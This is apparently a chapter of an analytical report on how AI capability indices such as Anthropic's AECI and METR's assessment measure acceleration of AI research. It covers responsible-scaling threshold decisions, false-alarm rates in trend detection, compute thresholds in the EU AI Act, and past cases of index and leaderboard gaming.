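The makers of the AGI score, Thompson's countdown and the AI Safety Clock publish no margin of error, so reporters would have to work one out themselves. News coverage of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a fairer test of whether the press reports uncertainty, because METR gave a range. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR.

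The Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) opened by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". It mentions well-specified tasks only further down, so people who read just the opening would think the estimate covered everything the company's AI can do. EconoTimes, a much smaller outlet, was more careful. Its headline, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), refers to benchmark progress, and the line below it warns of substantial uncertainty.

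Specialists changed the finding too. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave METR's range as a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. METR's range was a judgement about what would surprise its staff, not the result of a calculation, as a confidence interval is.

The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) explains clearly how METR timed human experts and then gave AI agents the same tasks, but it describes the resulting time horizon as the length of task that an agent could complete "reliably". METR's best-known figure is for a 50% success rate, so an employer who took the article literally might give a model tasks that it fails half the time.

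There seems to be no published experiment on how people interpret any of these gauges. Researchers could run one cheaply by telling some people that GPT-5 scored 57%, showing others the ten domain scores, including the zero for storing memories, and asking both groups when they expect AGI. If the groups gave very different dates, that would show that the choice to publish a total shapes opinion.

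### The index in a safety decision

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. One is for AI that speeds up AI research so much that two years of progress happen in one. In April 2026 the company had to decide whether a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had crossed that threshold.

Anthropic's usual tests had become too easy to be useful. In one, a model has to speed up the training of a language model, and a fourfold speed-up counts as four to eight hours of human work. Claude Mythos Preview achieved almost 52-fold, and its predecessor had already achieved 34-fold. Anthropic therefore added a measurement based on the ECI to the system card, the document that describes the model and its tests.

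Anthropic combined Epoch AI's public data with its own results to build an index it called the Anthropic ECI, or AECI. The combined data covered about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models and benchmarks appear in both datasets, so AECI scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's.

Anthropic then plotted the scores of its own record-setting models against time and fitted two straight lines that met at a chosen model. The slope ratio is the slope of the later line divided by the slope of the earlier one, so a ratio of 2 means that scores rose twice as fast after that model. The company tried each of the three models before Claude Mythos Preview as the meeting point. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the system card, lists the slopes.

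| Model at the bend | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The choice of where the line bends hardly affects the earlier slope, but it does affect the later one. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.6, the later line covers only the two months before Claude Mythos Preview. Its slope of 67.4 points a year amounts to a rise of about 11 points in those two months. If errors in the two scores had exaggerated that rise by three points, the true later slope would be about 3 times the earlier one instead of 4.28 times.

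Anthropic tested the result by repeating the fit 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. This checks the choice of benchmarks better than anything Epoch AI publishes for the ECI. It also refitted the index using only the data available at each past release date, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at the time. Anthropic named benchmark selection as its greatest uncertainty. Most of its benchmarks were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, which made that model's score less precise than the others.

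### Why a bend didn't count as a crossing

The AECI's growth had sped up by about the factor that the policy mentions, but Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused a doubling. Its most direct evidence was that it could trace the gains to human research, and the people responsible said that the models available at the time had given them little help. Anthropic acknowledged that it could substantiate this evidence the least in public, because the details were sensitive.

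The company also argued that the bend could not show how much Claude Mythos Preview would speed up the development of its successors, which is what the threshold concerns, because any help from AI in building the model had come from older models. This is correct, but it means that the AECI could never have given advance warning about the model under review.

Anthropic staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The company replied that research also needs computing power to test ideas, and estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. It had also followed up early claims that the model had made major research contributions, and found the contributions real but smaller than first thought. It acknowledged some selection bias, because it had followed up only positive claims.

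Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. The most important factor was everyday use of the model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer judged that it was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it.

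The AECI therefore didn't determine the decision, but it led Anthropic to explain publicly why its progress had sped up. The company also promised to keep watching the trend. It restricted access to the model because of the model's hacking ability, which it had measured with separate tests. Epoch AI later checked Anthropic's claim about this ability by combining about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a specialised version of the ECI, and agreed that the model was a major advance at turning software flaws into working attacks.

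### How often the alarm is false

Anthropic adapted the slope ratio from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which had tested the idea on artificial data. The paper simulated models whose capability rose in a straight line until a chosen date and then rose twice as fast, along with benchmarks that became steadily harder, and calculated noisy scores from them. A program given only the scores then had to estimate the capabilities, fit a line with a bend in it and determine whether progress had sped up.

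The program usually takes two to three months to detect a doubling, assuming moderate noise and that every model speeds up. Noise affected the delay most. Increasing the noise from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. The size of the acceleration had surprisingly little effect, and an eightfold jump was not much easier to detect than a doubling.

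False alarms are a bigger problem than delay. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports an average false-alarm rate of 38%, with rates ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. Suppose that before looking at the data, someone thinks there is a one-in-five chance that progress has doubled in speed, and that the program never misses a real doubling. In 100 such cases, it would raise 20 correct alarms and about 30 false ones, so only 40% of its alarms would be correct. Even at the lowest false-alarm rate, less than two-thirds would be correct.

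Anthropic addressed this problem by refitting the index at past dates, since a method that had raised an alarm at every release would deserve little trust. But the system card gives no false-alarm rate for this procedure, and in April the best remedy was to wait for more models.

### METR checks the trend

Before the AECI, Anthropic relied more on surveying its staff. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed, for other reasons, that the risk was very low, but asked for evidence that would give earlier warning.

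From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, including data on unreleased models. They estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to Mowshowitz, the scores of the public models alone could be explained by one big jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change in pace. Adding the unreleased models made that explanation much harder to defend and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

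*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers errors in the models' scores but not the choice of which models to include. The interval also leaves out uncertainty about how task difficulty is distributed. Changing the assumption about this distribution gives estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Lewis had made the same objection to the ECI, that the data alone can't determine the spacing of its scale.

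When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. If the second explanation is right, 1.9 may still be a fair estimate for Anthropic.

METR also had evidence that the public can't see. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The AECI was therefore the main evidence outsiders could examine for METR's conclusion, but not METR's main reason for reaching it. Anthropic's concern that the details would help competitors go faster is reasonable, but removing them leaves the public with the weaker part of the evidence.

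### From faster researchers to faster progress

An index can show that progress has sped up without showing why. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its computing power faster than before. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

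This estimate can be checked by calculating how much AI would have to help researchers before overall progress doubled, as Cotra (2026) does in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment. Capability grows through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If only progress in algorithms speeds up, it must become perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the supply of computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, researchers' output has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra then raises the figure to about ten, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

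In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up in October at about twelvefold. That would be enough by Cotra's estimate but far too little by Anthropic's reasoning in April, which implies that fortyfold is needed, ten times the fourfold gain staff reported then. Both calculations rest on uncertain assumptions about how much labour matters compared with computing power, and self-reported speed is poor evidence in any case. This disagreement is a good reason to measure progress directly with an index, even an imprecise one.

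### A threshold at two

Imprecision matters more when a policy depends on a particular number. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less certain, giving a central estimate slightly below two and adding that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

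Measurements this uncertain can't distinguish 1.97 from 2. A better rule would state how probable a doubling has to be before the company acts. With a central estimate close to two, that probability would have been near 50%, and a company that wanted an early warning would probably act at a much lower probability.

The threshold's wording leaves room for dispute even when the estimate is known. Cotra describes it as requiring that capabilities progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that the increase be plausibly attributable to AI. METR compared recent progress with a period that included a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic, so recent progress could be less than 1.9 times Anthropic's fastest earlier rate. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, AI alone raised the pace to only about 1.8 times the old rate. Cotra still concluded that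 Anthropic had crossed the threshold, which is a fair reading because the policy requires only that the attribution be plausible.

An acceleration that the company only expects also counts under the policy. Days before METR's report, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones. The AECI is relevant to the rate of progress, but the expectation about future models was a judgement.

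That judgement was necessary because a general index may not reflect the particular ability that a policy is about. The August risk report described an unreleased model that was only 1.5 points ahead on the AECI, or about a month of progress, but the company's newer models scored much higher than earlier ones on a test of how well they could stand in for Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, guesses that the company built the unreleased model for internal work, without the usual range of general skills. If so, anyone who watched only the index would have missed a model unusually good at speeding up research.

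### Numbers in law and in arguments about rivals

The European Union also has a numerical trigger, but it measures the amount of computation used in training rather than ability. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ basic calculations. A developer can count these before anyone runs a benchmark, and nobody has to choose tests or decide how to weight them.

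The drawback is that models keep getting more capable for the same amount of computation. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, as estimated in the paper behind the ECI, a model trained in 2026 with 3 × 10²³ calculations would match one trained in 2024 with 10²⁵, yet fall far below the legal trigger. The rate is very uncertain, but there is no doubt that the computation needed is falling. European officials can correct for this by designating models on other grounds, including benchmark results.

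Indices also affect policy through estimates of how far open-weight or Chinese models lag behind. If a closed model acquires a dangerous ability, the lag is roughly the time a government has before people can download one with the same ability. Raschka's estimate of about three months in December 2026 would leave very little time to prepare.

That figure compares only released models. METR dated Anthropic's models from the day most employees could use them, and some of those models never reached the public. Open-weight models are therefore further behind the best models in existence than behind the best ones on sale. People worried about foreign competitors would want the larger figure, but those worried about criminals would care more about when a particular ability becomes available for download, which a general index may misdate. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, could be three months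 behind overall and further behind at hacking.

### When a good score is worth having

People have more reason to manipulate an index once something depends on it. The World Bank's Doing Business ranking compared how easy governments made it to run a company, and investors and politicians followed it closely. A minister told Ravallion about changing a few laws to climb the ranking, which the rules allowed.

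China ranked 78th in the 2018 edition of the World Bank's Doing Business ranking. The Bank later found irregularities in the data and calculated that the correct rank was 85th. In September 2021 the law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank had hired to investigate, reported that staff had altered China's data under pressure from the Bank's leaders, who were trying to raise capital from member countries at the time. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive when staff compiled the 2018 edition and by then head of the International Monetary Fund, denied any wrongdoing. The investigators also found improper changes to the data for Saudi Arabia and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition. The Bank abolished the ranking that month.

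The weak point was that the people who calculated the index worked for leaders with an interest in the result. Anthropic is in a similar position with the AECI, because it chooses the benchmarks, calculates the scores and decides whether it has crossed its own threshold. There is no evidence that it has adjusted the index to suit itself, and inviting METR, which took no payment, to examine the data was a real safeguard. But Anthropic could decline requests for data. A permanent arrangement would be safer if an outside body held some of the benchmarks and calculated the index itself.

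AI developers have also tuned models to a leaderboard. In April 2025 Meta announced that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, had come second on LMArena, which ranks chatbots by asking people to vote between two answers. Meta had entered an experimental version optimised for conversation, not the one it released to the public. When LMArena tested the public version, it ranked around 32nd. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the launch.

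Testing many versions and publishing the best result raises a score even if all the versions are equally good. If luck shifts each version's rating with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 will be about 20 points too high on average. The ECI avoids this problem with vote-based leaderboards because it excludes them, but a developer could still choose among many versions of a model by their scores on the benchmarks it includes.

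The Doomsday Clock has no formula, so nobody can train a model or pass a law to exploit one. That also makes it unsuitable as a trigger for policy. A government that promised to act when the Clock reached 60 seconds to midnight would be leaving the decision to the Bulletin's board, and officials could not calculate how close they were to that point. With the AECI, Anthropic and METR could at least argue about whether the figure was 1.4 or 1.9, and each could point to the models and assumptions behind the difference.
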